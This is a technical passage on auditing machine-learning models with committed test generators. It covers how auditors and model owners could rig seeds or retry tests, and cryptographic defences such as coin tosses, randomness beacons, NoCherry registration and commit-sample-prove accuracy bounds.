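### What outsiders can learn about a committed distribution

Unlike a list, a generator lets an inspector look at as many examples as they like without using up the test. The inspector supplies fresh random strings, and the auditor runs G on them and hands over the resulting items, known as spare draws. If G can produce a vast number of questions, the spare draws will almost certainly include none from the test. The loan generator can produce too few questions for this, so about 12 of 300 spare draws would also appear among the 1,000 test questions.

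If a flaw affects a share p of the items, m spare draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m.

| Share of items with the flaw | Missed by 100 draws | Missed by 300 draws | Missed by 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

Inspecting 300 draws is a reasonable check for flaws that affect at least 1% of items, but a poor one for much rarer flaws. It also depends on the inspector recognising the flaw on sight.

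An inspector can also detect a skew by counting how many spare draws fall in a given range. In 300 draws from the faulty loan generator, about 197 loans would be $56,000 or less, compared with about 168 under an even spread. Chance would rarely produce that gap, which is more than three standard deviations.

The inspector also needs to know that the spare draws came from the committed program. The auditor can open G to the inspector in confidence, but then one more person could leak it. Alternatively, the auditor can keep G hidden and prove facts about it.

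#### Proofs about a hidden program

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how to do this for secret rules of sale. A seller might want to keep a price formula hidden because it reveals the seller's costs, while buyers want assurance that the rules are fair and that the seller will follow them. In outline, the protocol has four steps:

1. The seller publishes a commitment to a program that contains the rules, with a zero-knowledge proof that the program has certain properties.
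2. The buyer states how much the goods are worth to them.
3. Fresh public random bits arrive.
4. The seller announces the outcome and proves in zero knowledge that the committed program produces it from the buyer's statement and the random bits.

If the program is a generator and the outcome is a test item, this becomes a committed distribution, and the program stays hidden even after the test. Nobody seems to have built such a system for test items, but the proof that the item was drawn faithfully carries over. In one of their examples, a secret price determines only the odds of paying. If the price were $3 and the maximum $8, the buyer would pay $8 with probability 3/8 and otherwise nothing. The buyer learns whether to pay and gets a proof that the draw used the right odds, but doesn't learn the price.

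Public random bits could reveal something about how a hidden program works, since observers see both the bits and the outcome. Canetti and colleagues point out that the designer can prevent this by building a secret reshuffling of all possible random strings into the program before committing. This leaves the distribution unchanged, for the same reason as with the 24 loan generators.

Their main theorem covers any program, assuming that certain well-studied problems, such as those behind RSA encryption, are as hard as experts believe. If all the checks pass, the outcome almost certainly comes from a program that the designer fixed before the random bits arrived. The work for honest participants grows roughly in proportion to the program's running time, but this growth rate doesn't determine how many seconds or hours a real generator would need. Canetti and colleagues say that their small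 pricing examples could run on a smartwatch, but a program that writes test questions may be far larger.

The properties in step 1 can be any that can be stated precisely and proved in a reasonable length. An auditor could prove that the hidden generator gives each loan size the same probability, that every answer follows a published formula, and that the program always finishes within a set number of steps, which would rule out a filter that discards items forever. An auditor could also prove, without showing anyone the code, that no question has a probability above 1 in 25,600, which would rule out a table of 1,000 finished questions.

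Canetti and colleagues accept that their method does not help where someone has to judge the program by "eyeballing" it. Deciding whether a question is clear, or whether it is a trick, usually takes this kind of judgement. People can judge the wording of a few hundred spare draws, and a proof can cover rare branches that those draws would miss.

#### Why comparing two generators is hard

An auditor who rewrites a generator between March and June may want to show that the two tests are comparable because the old and new programs have the same distribution. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all items, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no items in common. The correct and faulty loan generators are about 0.096 apart, the difference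 between the 65.6% and 56% of questions that concern loans of $56,000 or less.

Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge*, proved that deciding whether two distributions are close or far apart, given efficient programs that sample from them, is complete for SZK, the class of problems that have statistical zero-knowledge proofs. In such a proof, even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Completeness means that the problem belongs to SZK and that every other problem in SZK translates into it, so a fast method that worked for every pair of generators would solve all of SZK, including problems whose difficulty cryptographers rely on. An auditor should therefore not expect a fast general test.

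In the standard version of the problem, as Berman and colleagues state it, "far" means a distance of at least 2/3 and "close" means at most 1/3. Even this distinction is hard to make in general, and it is too coarse for an audit. The two loan generators would count as close, although the skew between them can be enough to make a failing model pass.

Sampling does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose one generator outputs any of 2^60 equally likely questions, while another outputs only a secret, random-looking half of them. The statistical distance between their distributions is 1/2. But an inspector who does not know which half is missing will see distinct, sensible questions from both until repeats start to appear, after roughly a billion draws.

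Proving that two distributions differ is sometimes easier. The verifier secretly picks one of the two generators, draws an item from it, and asks the prover which generator it came from. This resembles the test with two coloured balls, except that the prover is sometimes wrong. At distance d, the best prover is right with probability (1 + d)/2. For the loan generators that is 54.8%, which the prover can reach by answering "faulty" whenever the loan is $56,000 or less. Over a thousand rounds, the prover would get about 548 right, instead of the 500 expected from random guessing.

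Berman and colleagues go further and give a protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier of the actual distance, to within any chosen tolerance. The verifier needs both programs, so the protocol does not work for a hidden generator. The theorem also limits only the verifier's work, so the prover's work could be impractical.

These results describe the hardest cases, but comparing two versions of the loan generator is easy, since anyone can list all 25,600 questions and add up their probabilities. An auditor who expects to update a generator can make comparison easier by keeping the code short and having it make a few separate choices, each with stated odds.

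### Whether the distribution resembles real use

The lender's customers write differently from the loan generator. They misspell words, forget to mention the term, and ask about compound interest or two loans at once. A model could score 99% on the generator's questions and still serve these customers badly. No commitment to G or proof about it would reveal this. A calculation of statistical distance could not reveal it either, because no program produces the customers' questions.

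An auditor can answer this objection by claiming less, for example by certifying only that the model reached 95% on simple-interest questions from a named generator. That is honest, but it may be of little use to a regulator who wants to know about customers.

The auditor could also build the generator from real material, for example by committing to 50,000 questions that customers asked last year and using randomness generated later to choose 1,000. The questions are realistic, but they reflect last year, and someone still has to check how the auditor assembled the records. Rajore and colleagues mention that the data source, the selection and filtering, and the labelers' backgrounds affect whether a test set is representative. A commitment also cannot show that each entry is real. Karamuk and colleagues note that someone can commit to the hash of data that does not exist yet, and that this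 is discovered only if the draw selects that entry.

Where recent questions matter most, the auditor can add a second test and commit to a procedure for collecting its questions, such as taking every question customers send in the first week of the following month. This test relies on people to collect and label the questions, and their work is harder to check than a program's. Comparing scores on the two tests would at least show how far the generator's results carry over to real customer questions.

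Hand-written tests can be unrepresentative too, but a generator lets critics point to what is missing. Anyone who reads the four loan templates will see that none mentions compound interest.

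## Who chooses the seed

A committed generator fixes the probability of each question, but the seed determines which questions the model has to answer. In the protocol described so far, the auditor draws the seed alone and unobserved. The PRF's security definition does not cover an auditor who picks the key, because it assumes that the key is chosen at random and protects only against people who don't know it.

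A dishonest auditor who chooses the seed can privately try seeds until one gives a convenient test, which is called seed grinding. A good PRF even helps with this, because each new seed gives what amounts to a fresh random test.

### What grinding achieves

Suppose a model would answer 85% of the generator's questions correctly, and the pass mark is 180 out of 200. On a random seed it passes with probability 0.0255. An auditor who wants it to pass, perhaps because the model's owner pays for the audit, can try N seeds and commit to the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one seed gives a pass is 1 − (1 − 0.0255)^N, which is 23% for 10 seeds, 50% for 27 and 92% for 100.

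Trying a seed can take very little compute. The loan generator has only 25,600 questions, so someone with access to the model can run it once on all of them, record which ones it gets right, and then score any seed by looking up 200 entries. Scoring a million seeds would take a few minutes. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them would give this model, which answers 85% of questions correctly, a score of 191 or more. A longer test increases the compute needed for grinding but doesn't prevent it. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 900, the same model passes about one random test in 490,000, so someone with a lookup table could still find a passing seed.

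In an honest arrangement, the auditor has no access to the confidential model but can still test seeds on a similar public model. Suppose the two models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5. By a rough normal approximation, an auditor who tries 100 seeds and keeps the one on which the public model does best raises the confidential model's chance of passing from 2.5% to a little over 20%. An auditor who wants the confidential model to fail would keep the seed on which the public model does worst.

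A checker cannot tell from the opened record that the auditor searched for a favorable seed. The commitment opens correctly, every item matches, and the seed looks like any other 256-bit string, because choosing the best of 100 seeds reduces its entropy by less than seven bits. To detect the search, the checker would have to know how many seeds the auditor tried in private. The remedies therefore all take the final choice of seed away from the auditor.

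### Tossing a coin together

The auditor and the owner can choose the seed jointly, so that neither has to trust the other's randomness:

1. The auditor draws a random 256-bit string a and publishes a commitment to it, along with the commitment to the generator.
2. The owner commits to the model and sends a random 256-bit string b.
3. The auditor computes the seed as a XOR b, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
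4. The auditor runs the test and opens a afterwards.

The seed is uniformly random if either string is random and the other party fixed theirs without knowing it. The auditor can't try different values of a to get a favorable seed, because it commits to a before receiving b. The owner can't do the same with b, because the commitment hides a. This also keeps the owner from learning the questions until the auditor sends them.

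If the auditor sent a in the clear, the owner could try many values of b and keep the best. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation and the Role of Dropout* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) describes this attack in a different setting, where a server collects statistics from people who add random noise to their own answers. A cheating participant can generate many valid reports and submit the most damaging one. The paper's protocol makes each participant commit to a share of the randomness before the server sends its own share, so the participant can produce only one report.

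A participant can still look at that report and withhold it. Coin tosses have the same weakness, because one party always learns the result first and can quit if it is bad. If the others agree to start again, quitting becomes a slow form of grinding. If an 85% model's side gets three excused restarts, it has four draws, and the model's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

In an audit, the two parties can use this in different ways. The auditor learns the questions as soon as b arrives, but can only guess from a public model how the owner's model will do on them, so abandoning the toss is only as useful as that guess. The owner learns the questions later, but can run the model, see that it fails and report a crash. The parties can remove the owner's advantage by agreeing beforehand that a missing proof counts as a failure. The same rule doesn't work for the auditor, since failing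 the owner when the auditor disappears would reward an auditor who wants the model to fail. Recording every audit that begins helps more, because others can then count the abandoned ones.

Sun and colleagues found that withholding does less damage than free manipulation for three of the four statistical methods they analysed. In the worst case, the error due to the attack is smaller by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of categories. They also describe an earlier protocol that encrypts each report so that its sender cannot read it before submitting it, but this takes over 20 minutes of computation on each side. An audit already has part of this protection because the auditor cannot see the model's answers in advance.

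A seed is harder to rig when more people contribute to it. SMT-COMP, an annual contest for programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied, seeds its random choices with the sum of numbers that the entrants submit. The organisers see these numbers and could adjust their own contribution, so the sum also includes the opening value of a stock-market index on a later date.

If the auditor and the owner cooperate, a coin toss between them doesn't assure the public that the seed was chosen fairly. They can repeat the toss in private and publish the transcript they like best. The public can trust the seed only if it also depends on some input that neither of them controls.

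### Hashing the commitments

One option is to compute the seed as a hash of the commitments to the generator and the model. This requires no extra message or outside service, and anyone can recompute the seed. Neither party seems to choose it, since changing a commitment changes the hash unpredictably.

But grinding only requires that the test change unpredictably with each try. As with a model commitment fed into the PRF, an owner who commits last and has the generator can re-salt the same model until it gets a test it passes. The 85% model needs about 39 salts on average. An auditor who commits last has the same power. A deliberately slow hash makes each try take longer, but a party with 39 computers can try 39 salts at once.

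Many zero-knowledge proofs safely use the same method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, to replace a verifier's random challenges with a hash of the prover's messages. It is safe there because designers make the chance of cheating on any one try so small, often around 2^-128, that even an enormous number of tries will almost certainly fail. A 200-question test, by contrast, has a one-in-39 chance of going wrong on each try. Hashing the commitments is therefore suitable only where the grinder's chance of success per try is negligible, and hardly any accuracy test of practical length meets that standard for a model close to the pass mark.

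### Using a public beacon

To stop grinding, the seed has to depend on something that does not yet exist when the parties commit. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US standards institute, gives a general procedure:

1. Publish a statement S that describes exactly what the random value will decide and names a future time t.
2. At time t, take the beacon's output R and compute the seed Z = Hash(S‖R), where ‖ means that one string follows the other.
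3. Do what S promised, using Z for all the randomness.

Including S means that two audits using the same beacon value get different seeds. It doesn't let the writer of S grind, because R is still unknown when S is published. For an audit, S would contain the commitments to the generator and the model, the number of items, the pass mark and the rule for turning Z into r_1, r_2 and so on.

*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) explains the purpose of a beacon with an example from quality control. A producer who can predict which goods an inspector will sample can falsify all the others, and an inspector who can secretly control the sample can make the producer look better or worse. A beacon protects each from the other and lets third parties check the draw afterwards.

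The NIST beacon emits 512 random bits every minute. Each output, called a pulse, includes a timestamp, a digital signature and a hash of the previous pulse, so the operator can't change past pulses unnoticed. The operator could still cheat by computing pulses in advance. The format that Kelsey and colleagues specify therefore lets pulses include outside values that nobody could have known earlier, and a pulse that contains such a value can't have been computed before the value was known.

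Each pulse also includes a commitment to a random value that the beacon will reveal in the next pulse, which lets users combine beacons. Operators whose beacons pulse at the same moment must fix their values before seeing one another's, so the combined result is sound if even one operator is honest. Peralta, in *The NIST Randomness Beacon*, adds that a "cooked" number could target only one application. An operator who chose a pulse to favour one lender's model could not control its effect on everyone else who used that minute's value.

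The drand network, run by a group called the League of Entropy, spreads trust across nodes that jointly produce a signature every three seconds. The random value is a hash of that signature. Any large enough group of nodes can complete the signature, so a single node can't block an unfavorable result by going silent. Each round also has only one valid signature, so no one can try many signatures and pick the one that gives the best result. Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO, the random value that the Ethereum blockchain produces, because the participants whose turns come last in each period can bias it by withholding their contributions, just as a party can bias a coin toss by walking away.

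#### An audit set that many auditors can share

Couteau and colleagues show a use for a purely public seed. Once a lottery or beacon has determined the questions, the owner runs the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check claims about the results with much less work.

Their guarantee depends on g, the gap between the largest error in a claimed score that the audit should accept and the smallest that it must reject. If the parties fix k yes-or-no scoring rules beforehand, the audit needs

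m ≥ 8 ln(2k/δ) / g²

questions for every measured score to be within g/4 of its true value, except with probability δ. With a gap of 5 percentage points and δ = 1%, one scoring rule needs 16,955 questions, while ten rules need 24,323. Adding nine more measurements costs only 43% more questions, and the owner can reuse the model's answers for all of them. An auditor then checks a number of answers proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g².

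Because the auditor checks so few answers, it must pick them unpredictably. An owner who knew which answers the auditor would check could falsify the rest. Couteau and colleagues warn that the public value used to select the questions can't also supply the auditor's later challenges.

"Unbiasable" can be read partly in economic terms, to mean that nobody with a stake in the audit should have a feasible and worthwhile way to steer the public value. A lottery is a natural choice because anyone able to rig it would normally have a more profitable use for that ability. This argument is good for a small lender's audit but weaker for a certificate that a very large company needs to sell its main product.

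The owner sees a beacon value at the same time as everyone else, so the auditor cannot reuse the items, as with a lottery result. NIST warns users of its beacon not to use the values as secret keys, which is what this scheme would do if it used a beacon value alone as the PRF key.

#### Small seeds and convenient seeds

A public value also needs enough possible outcomes. Election auditors faced this problem when they chose which precincts' ballots to recount by hand. Many experts recommended rolling dice for every choice. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) argues that a cryptographic generator started from a random seed could also make the choices. This saves many dice rolls, but auditors may be tempted to use a very short seed, which has few possible values.

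Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, treats the audit as a game in which an attacker chooses which precincts to tamper with and wins if the auditor samples none of them. He points out that small seeds give the attacker an advantage. Suppose the auditor samples 50 of 1,000 precincts using a seed of three decimal digits. The attacker can list all 1,000 possible samples beforehand and count how often each precinct appears. Precincts appear 50 times on average, but by chance the ten least-sampled appear only about 32 times each. An attacker who tampers with those ten gets caught about 28% of the time, compared with about 40% for ten random precincts.

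If the generator is public and the seed has only 1,000 possible values, a 200-question audit has at most 200,000 possible questions, and the owner can train on all of them before committing. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 outcomes, or fewer than 24 bits, so an audit that takes its seed from such a lottery would need eleven draws to reach 256 bits.

The auditor must also specify the public value exactly before it appears. "The closing price of a stock index" leaves open which index, which day and how many decimal places, and a few such choices can give hundreds of seeds to try. The same problem arises with elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many encryption standards. Standards bodies tried to reassure users by deriving curves from seeds or from familiar constants such as π. In 2015, Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed that this guaranteed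 little. They used seemingly innocent procedures to produce curves whose coefficients contained the hexadecimal string BADA55. They estimated that the plausible variations in one such procedure gave an attacker enough freedom to find a curve with a weakness that only one curve in a million has.

The same freedom would be more than enough for an auditor who wanted the 85% model to pass. A familiar number therefore doesn't prove that the auditor was honest unless the auditor announced the whole rule before the number was known.

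### Combining a committed secret with a beacon value

The auditor needs a seed that nobody could have chosen and that stays secret after the draw. Combining a committed secret with a later beacon value provides one. NIST describes this as a refinement of its procedure, in which S also contains a commitment to a secret value. The person who knows the secret later combines it with the pulse to derive the seed, and either reveals the secret or proves in zero knowledge that they used it properly. NIST intends this to stop even a malicious beacon from predicting the seed, but it also hides the seed from the model owner.

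For an audit, the order is as follows:

1. The auditor commits to the generator G and to a random secret s, and names the beacon round that will supply the random value.
2. The owner commits to the model.
3. The beacon emits R.
4. The auditor computes k = PRF_s(R) and uses k as the seed of this audit, so that r_i = PRF_k(audit identifier, i) and item i = G(r_i).
5. The owner receives the items and proves the score.

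Steps 1 and 2 can happen in either order, but both must come before step 3. Because G and s are already fixed when R appears, the auditor can't grind, or plant trick questions for a known seed. The owner can read R but cannot compute k without s. The beacon's operator doesn't know s either, so it can't tell which pulse would help or hurt a model. An auditor and an owner working together still cannot choose the questions unless the operator helps them, since an operator who knew s could grind R.

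The construction needs slightly more from the PRF than the definition guarantees, because the auditor knows s and may have chosen it maliciously. A PRF could have one key that gives the same output for every input and still be secure by the definition, since a random draw would almost never hit that key. But an auditor could deliberately commit to it and know k before the beacon value is published. No such key is known for HMAC-SHA256, and cryptographers often treat it as a random function, which would rule one out. Treating it that way is an extra assumption, which a system's designers should state.

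Setting k = s XOR R is simpler and doesn't need the assumption, because k is uniformly random for any s that the auditor fixed beforehand, even maliciously. But R is public, so anyone who learns k can compute s, and the auditor would need a new secret for every audit. With the PRF, one committed secret can serve many audits, each with its own beacon round, and disclosing k for one audit reveals nothing useful about the others. Disclosing k alone doesn't prove that it came from s, but a verifiable random function could supply that proof without revealing s.

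The options differ mainly in who could still interfere.

| Source of the seed | Order of events | Who can steer it | Who can compute the items before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | Auditor commits, then owner commits to the model | The auditor, by grinding | The auditor |
| Coin toss | Auditor commits to a share, then owner commits to the model and sends a share | Either party by walking away, or both together | The auditor |
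| Hash of the commitments | Both commit, then anyone computes the hash | Whoever commits last | Anyone with the generator |
| Beacon value | Both commit, then the beacon emits a value | The beacon's operators | Anyone with the generator |
| Committed secret and beacon value | Both commit, then the beacon emits a value | Only the auditor and the beacon's operators together | The auditor |

The last two rows assume that each audit has only one set of commitments. An auditor could publish 100 commitments to 100 different secrets, wait for the beacon, compute all 100 tests and present the most convenient one as the real audit. The auditor could also commit once, dislike the result, claim that a file was lost and start again with a new round. In both cases the auditor is grinding, even though each draw was fair.

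### How NoCherry limits redraws

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues for sampling a private dataset, addresses a dishonest dataset holder who wants the randomly opened items to look better than the rest. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if one honest draw catches the holder with probability P, a holder who makes g hidden draws and shows the best one escapes with probability 1 − P^g.

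| Bad items among 1,000, with 10% opened | Escape with one draw | Escape with five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

Five draws hardly help a holder with fifty bad items, but a holder with ten goes from probably being caught to probably escaping. Deterring cheating would then take enormous penalties. Karamuk and colleagues consider a holder with one bad item and a 10% sampling rate. With one honest draw, a penalty of at least nine times the gain from cheating deters this holder. With five hidden draws, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

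#### Fixing one round for everyone

The protocol has to establish that the commitment existed before the beacon value did. A timestamp from the holder proves nothing, so the holder registers the commitment with several servers that independent operators run:

1. The holder signs a commitment to the items, which includes the sampling rate and the number a of the current beacon round.
2. The holder sends it to all the servers at once.
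3. Each server notes the time on its own clock and accepts the commitment only if round a has begun and round a + 2 is still more than a second away. The rule allows one second for clock error.
4. When round a + 2 arrives, its value determines which items the holder must open. Each server signs a receipt that records the commitment, the registration time and the selection.
5. The holder opens the selected items, and anyone with the receipts can check everything offline.

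A server that receives the commitment too late must reject it rather than switch to a later round. Karamuk and colleagues tested the alternative, in which each server uses the next round after the commitment arrives. They sent the same commitment to three servers and varied the delay between the first and last arrival. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the servers disagreed on the round in half of the 60 trials, and with a delay of 3 seconds they disagreed in all of them. In nearly every disagreement, the two rounds selected different items, so the holder would have had two samples to choose from.

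With the rule in place, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and every accepted one used round a + 2. Many rejections came from trials where the researchers deliberately waited several seconds before submitting. The rule gives the holder only two to five seconds to reach every server. When the holder relied on a public relay's "latest" round, which often lags, the servers accepted only 70% of immediate submissions. Checking that round against the holder's own clock raised this to 97%. All three servers ran locally, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays over a real network.

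The result holds only if the person relying on the audit names the required servers in advance and demands a receipt from each. A dishonest server can sign a false registration time, and checking that receipt alone would not reveal it. But one honest server among those required is enough, because it will refuse to sign for a commitment that arrives after the value is public.

#### One name, one draw

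Registration alone would still let the holder register five commitments in the same round. NoCherry therefore gives each audit a name made up of the holder's public key, a series name and a sequence number, and a server accepts only one commitment under each name. If the relying party fixes the name beforehand and demands a receipt from every required server, at most one commitment can have a complete set of receipts, as long as one of those servers is honest.

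A holder who dislikes the draw may try to avoid the audit by withholding the receipts, blaming a server that failed to answer, and asking to use a new name. The relying party therefore queries the servers directly after the beacon round. If any server has a commitment that the holder signed under the agreed name, the audit uses that commitment and fails unless the holder produces a complete record for it. The relying party accepts a new name only if every required server answers and none lists the old one. These rules mean that an honest holder fails the audit if one server breaks down at the wrong moment.

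The same rules could govern an auditor's seed, although no published system seems to apply them this way. The auditor would register the commitments to G and s, together with the owner's commitment to the model, under a name both parties had agreed on. The beacon round could be hours away instead of seconds, to allow for slow servers. The servers would certify only that one set of commitments existed before the named round, and they could not compute the items because they would not know s. Later checks would have to show that k came from s and that round's value. If the auditor refused to open s, outsiders would at least know which audit was missing.

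The name rule limits draws under one identity, but an auditor can freely create new signing keys. An auditor with ten keys could register ten audits, and the rule would not protect a relying party who accepted any of them. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to the organisation that runs the audits. They plan a benchmark of video models shared among several institutions, each of which joins by invitation and runs one server under one accountable identity. A regulator could do the equivalent with a public register that assigns each audit its name and its auditor before anyone draws a secret.

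## What a passed audit shows about the model

If neither party can steer the seed, a model's score on the test is evidence of how it would perform on all the questions the generator could have produced. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of items and on the margin between the measured score and the certified one. Luck and colleagues calculated both for truly random items, so applying their results to items computed from a seed requires a further argument.

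### The commit-sample-prove theorem

In the protocol of Luck and colleagues, the owner commits to a model before the auditor draws n independent items from a distribution D. The model's measured error is the share of those items it gets wrong. The auditor wants to know the model's true error, which is the probability that it gets a fresh item from D wrong.

The auditor chooses a permitted error t and a tolerance d, and passes the model if its measured error is at most t + d. The theorem then gives two guarantees:

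- A model with a true error of t or less fails with probability at most 2·exp(−2nd²).
- A model with a true error above t + 2d passes with probability at most 2·exp(−2nd²), plus the chance that the owner cheats the zero-knowledge proof, which designers can make tiny.

Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 items and d = 0.02, so 2·exp(−2nd²) = 2·exp(−8) ≈ 0.00067. If t is 3%, the pass mark is 95%. A model with 97% true accuracy almost always passes, and a model below 93% almost never does. The theorem gives no guarantee for models in between, and one with exactly 95% true accuracy passes about half the time.

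The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of n independent results strays far from its expected value. It applies to a model that the owner chose before seeing the items. A commitment nearly guarantees this, but most practical schemes only make it infeasible to find a second model that matches the same commitment, and one may still exist. The proof therefore has to rule out the possibility that the owner proves the score of a model chosen to suit the items.

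Luck and colleagues do this with a thought experiment. They take a copy of the cheating owner's program, extract the model behind its proof, rewind the program to just after the commitment, and feed it new random items until they can extract a model again. This takes at most two extractions on average. If both models are the same, that model passed a test drawn after it was fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If they differ, the procedure has opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property rules out.

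The same method works for other properties, though some need far more data. One example is demographic parity, which compares how often a model approves people in two groups. Luck and colleagues prove that a pass limits the true gap to t + 4d, with an error probability of at most 4·exp(−2nd²), where n is now the size of the smaller group. If a lender's test has 10,000 applicants but only 500 in the smaller group, then d is 0.077 at a 1% error probability, so the true gap could be up to 31 percentage points above t after a pass.

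### How many items the auditor needs

With n = 500 items and a 1% risk, setting 2·exp(−2nd²) to 0.01 gives d = 0.073. A model that passes by answering 95% of the items correctly could have a true error rate of up to 12.3%.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple because it doesn't depend on the model's error rate. Results vary less when errors are rare, so an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. In the table, the pass mark is 95%, and a model with the stated true error rate has a 1% chance of passing.

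| Items | Tolerance d | Largest true error by the theorem | Largest true error by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.5% | 16.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

An auditor with 1,000 items should use the exact calculation. At that size, the theorem doesn't guarantee a pass even for a nearly perfect model, because t would have to be below zero. Yet a model with 97% accuracy almost never fails such a test.

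Halving the tolerance takes four times as many items. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids this when the auditor can only draw random samples and the error rates are well away from 0% and 100%. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% takes only 43% more items.

If a test allows no mistakes, Couteau and colleagues show that ln(1/risk)/g items are enough to reject any model with an error above g, where risk is the chance that such a model passes. For g = 5% and a 1% risk, this is 93 items. A model with 99% true accuracy would fail the 93-item test about 61% of the time, so a test that allows no mistakes suits only tasks where the owner can be expected to make no errors.

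Every extra item also gives the owner another slow inference to prove.

### From random items to pseudorandom ones

Luck and colleagues have no pseudorandom step, so the move to items computed from a seed s needs its own proof, which also has to cover the commitment to s that the owner sees. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it uses two standard techniques from cryptography. It compares three versions of an audit:

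1. In the real audit, the owner sees a commitment to s, commits to a model, and receives items computed with PRF_s.
2. In the second version, the auditor commits to a string of zeros instead of s but still computes the items with PRF_s.
3. In the third version, the auditor also replaces PRF_s with a truly random function, which returns independent random bits for each new input.

In version 3 the items are independent random draws, so the theorem applies. If a bad model's chance of passing is nearly the same in all three versions, the theorem also covers the real audit.

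If the chance differed noticeably between versions 1 and 2, someone could use the audit to get a clue about what a commitment contains. They would pick s and receive a commitment to either s or zeros, without knowing which. Since they know s, they could compute the items, let the owner's program choose a model, and see whether it passes. The hiding property rules out any feasible way to get such a clue. Luck and colleagues use the same kind of dummy commitment to prove that their protocol keeps the model secret.

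If a model's pass rate differed noticeably between versions 2 and 3, that difference could be used to tell the PRF from a random function. For example, if a bad model passed 5% of the PRF-derived tests and 0.07% of the random ones, guessing "PRF" after every pass and "random" after every failure would be right 52.5% of the time. If the PRF is secure, no feasible method of guessing can do noticeably better than 50%.

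The proof must replace the commitment to s with a commitment to zeros before it replaces the PRF with a random function. The definition of a PRF doesn't cover an attacker who also holds another value computed from the key, such as a commitment to it. After the first replacement, s is used only as the PRF key.

The owner may choose the model after seeing the commitment to s, so whoever runs these tests must also check that the chosen model is bad. They can do this by estimating its true error on fresh items drawn with their own random bits. Using an estimate makes the final bound slightly looser.

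The probability that a bad model passes is at most the theorem's bound on sampling error plus the largest advantages a feasible attacker could have against the commitment and the PRF. An attacker who could only guess 256-bit keys would succeed with probability 2^−176 after 2^80 guesses. For 10,000 items and d = 0.02, nearly all the risk is therefore the 0.00067 from ordinary sampling. The same argument limits the probability that a good model fails.

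If the auditor computes the audit's seed as k = PRF_s(R) from a beacon value R, the proof needs one more step, which replaces k with a random string. If the beacon value itself is the seed, the seed is not secret. Karamuk and colleagues use a version of this case and assume that HMAC-SHA256 outputs look random for any inputs fixed before the key is drawn, even though everybody learns the key afterwards.

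### What fails without each condition

The seed has to be uniformly random, a condition that an auditor who grinds seeds breaks.

The owner also has to fix the model before any item or part of s leaks. Otherwise the model can depend on the items, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Even a partial leak can help the owner, since a model that answers 90% of questions correctly needs to memorise only half the test to reach an expected score of 95%. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, neural networks trained with knowledge of the audit data averaged 88.8% accuracy on those data and 69.8% on held-out data.

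A partial leak of the seed can be as bad as a full one. If an owner learns 200 of the 256 bits and has a few items from an earlier audit with the same seed, it can search the remaining 2^56 possibilities. A thousand machines each trying a billion seeds per second would finish in about 20 hours. Past items alone don't help, because a PRF stays secure against someone who has seen its outputs on other inputs.

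If a model answers partly at random, as language models often do, its owner has to commit to the sampling settings and to a rule for the random choices, as well as to the weights. Otherwise the owner could run the model several times on each question and submit the best answer. With five independent runs per question, a model that gets each question right in 80% of its runs would score 99.97% on average.

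The auditor must be able to compute the verdict with a feasible amount of work, because the comparison between PRF-derived and random items consists of running the audit and noting the result. For example, a rule might pass a model only if some 256-bit seed generates exactly the items used. Every PRF-derived test would satisfy this rule and almost no random test would, but checking it on random items would mean trying 2^256 seeds. Ordinary scoring, where a program compares the model's answer with the correct one, easily meets the condition.

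The argument is harder to apply to human grading. Graders can't search for seeds either, so it plausibly holds if they follow instructions fixed before the draw. But the owner's graders and the auditor's may disagree. Couteau and colleagues show that if the two groups' scores differ by κ on average, the usable gap between acceptable and unacceptable error shrinks by 2κ. With a gap of 5 percentage points and an average disagreement of 2 points, 1 point is left, and the audit needs about 25 times as many items.

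Finally, the verdict must be settled before the auditor opens s, because the derivation replaces the commitment to s with a commitment to zeros, which nobody could open to s. In practice, opening s early also helps an owner who can still change something, such as which of several committed models to submit. Once the score is proven for one committed model, opening s cannot change that score.

### Owners who try again

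The theorem covers one attempt. An owner whose model fails can adjust it, commit again and take a new test. Fresh items keep the new model from benefiting from the old questions, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A model with 94% true accuracy passes a 1,000-item test with a 95% mark about 10% of the time, so it will probably pass at least once in seven attempts.

If the generator is public, an owner can privately test a thousand models on items generated from its own random seeds and submit the best one. This doesn't inflate the audit score, because the audit items are independent of the items used to choose the model. Private testing helps the owner find a model that does better on the generator's distribution, though the model may do better only because it was trained on the generator's templates.

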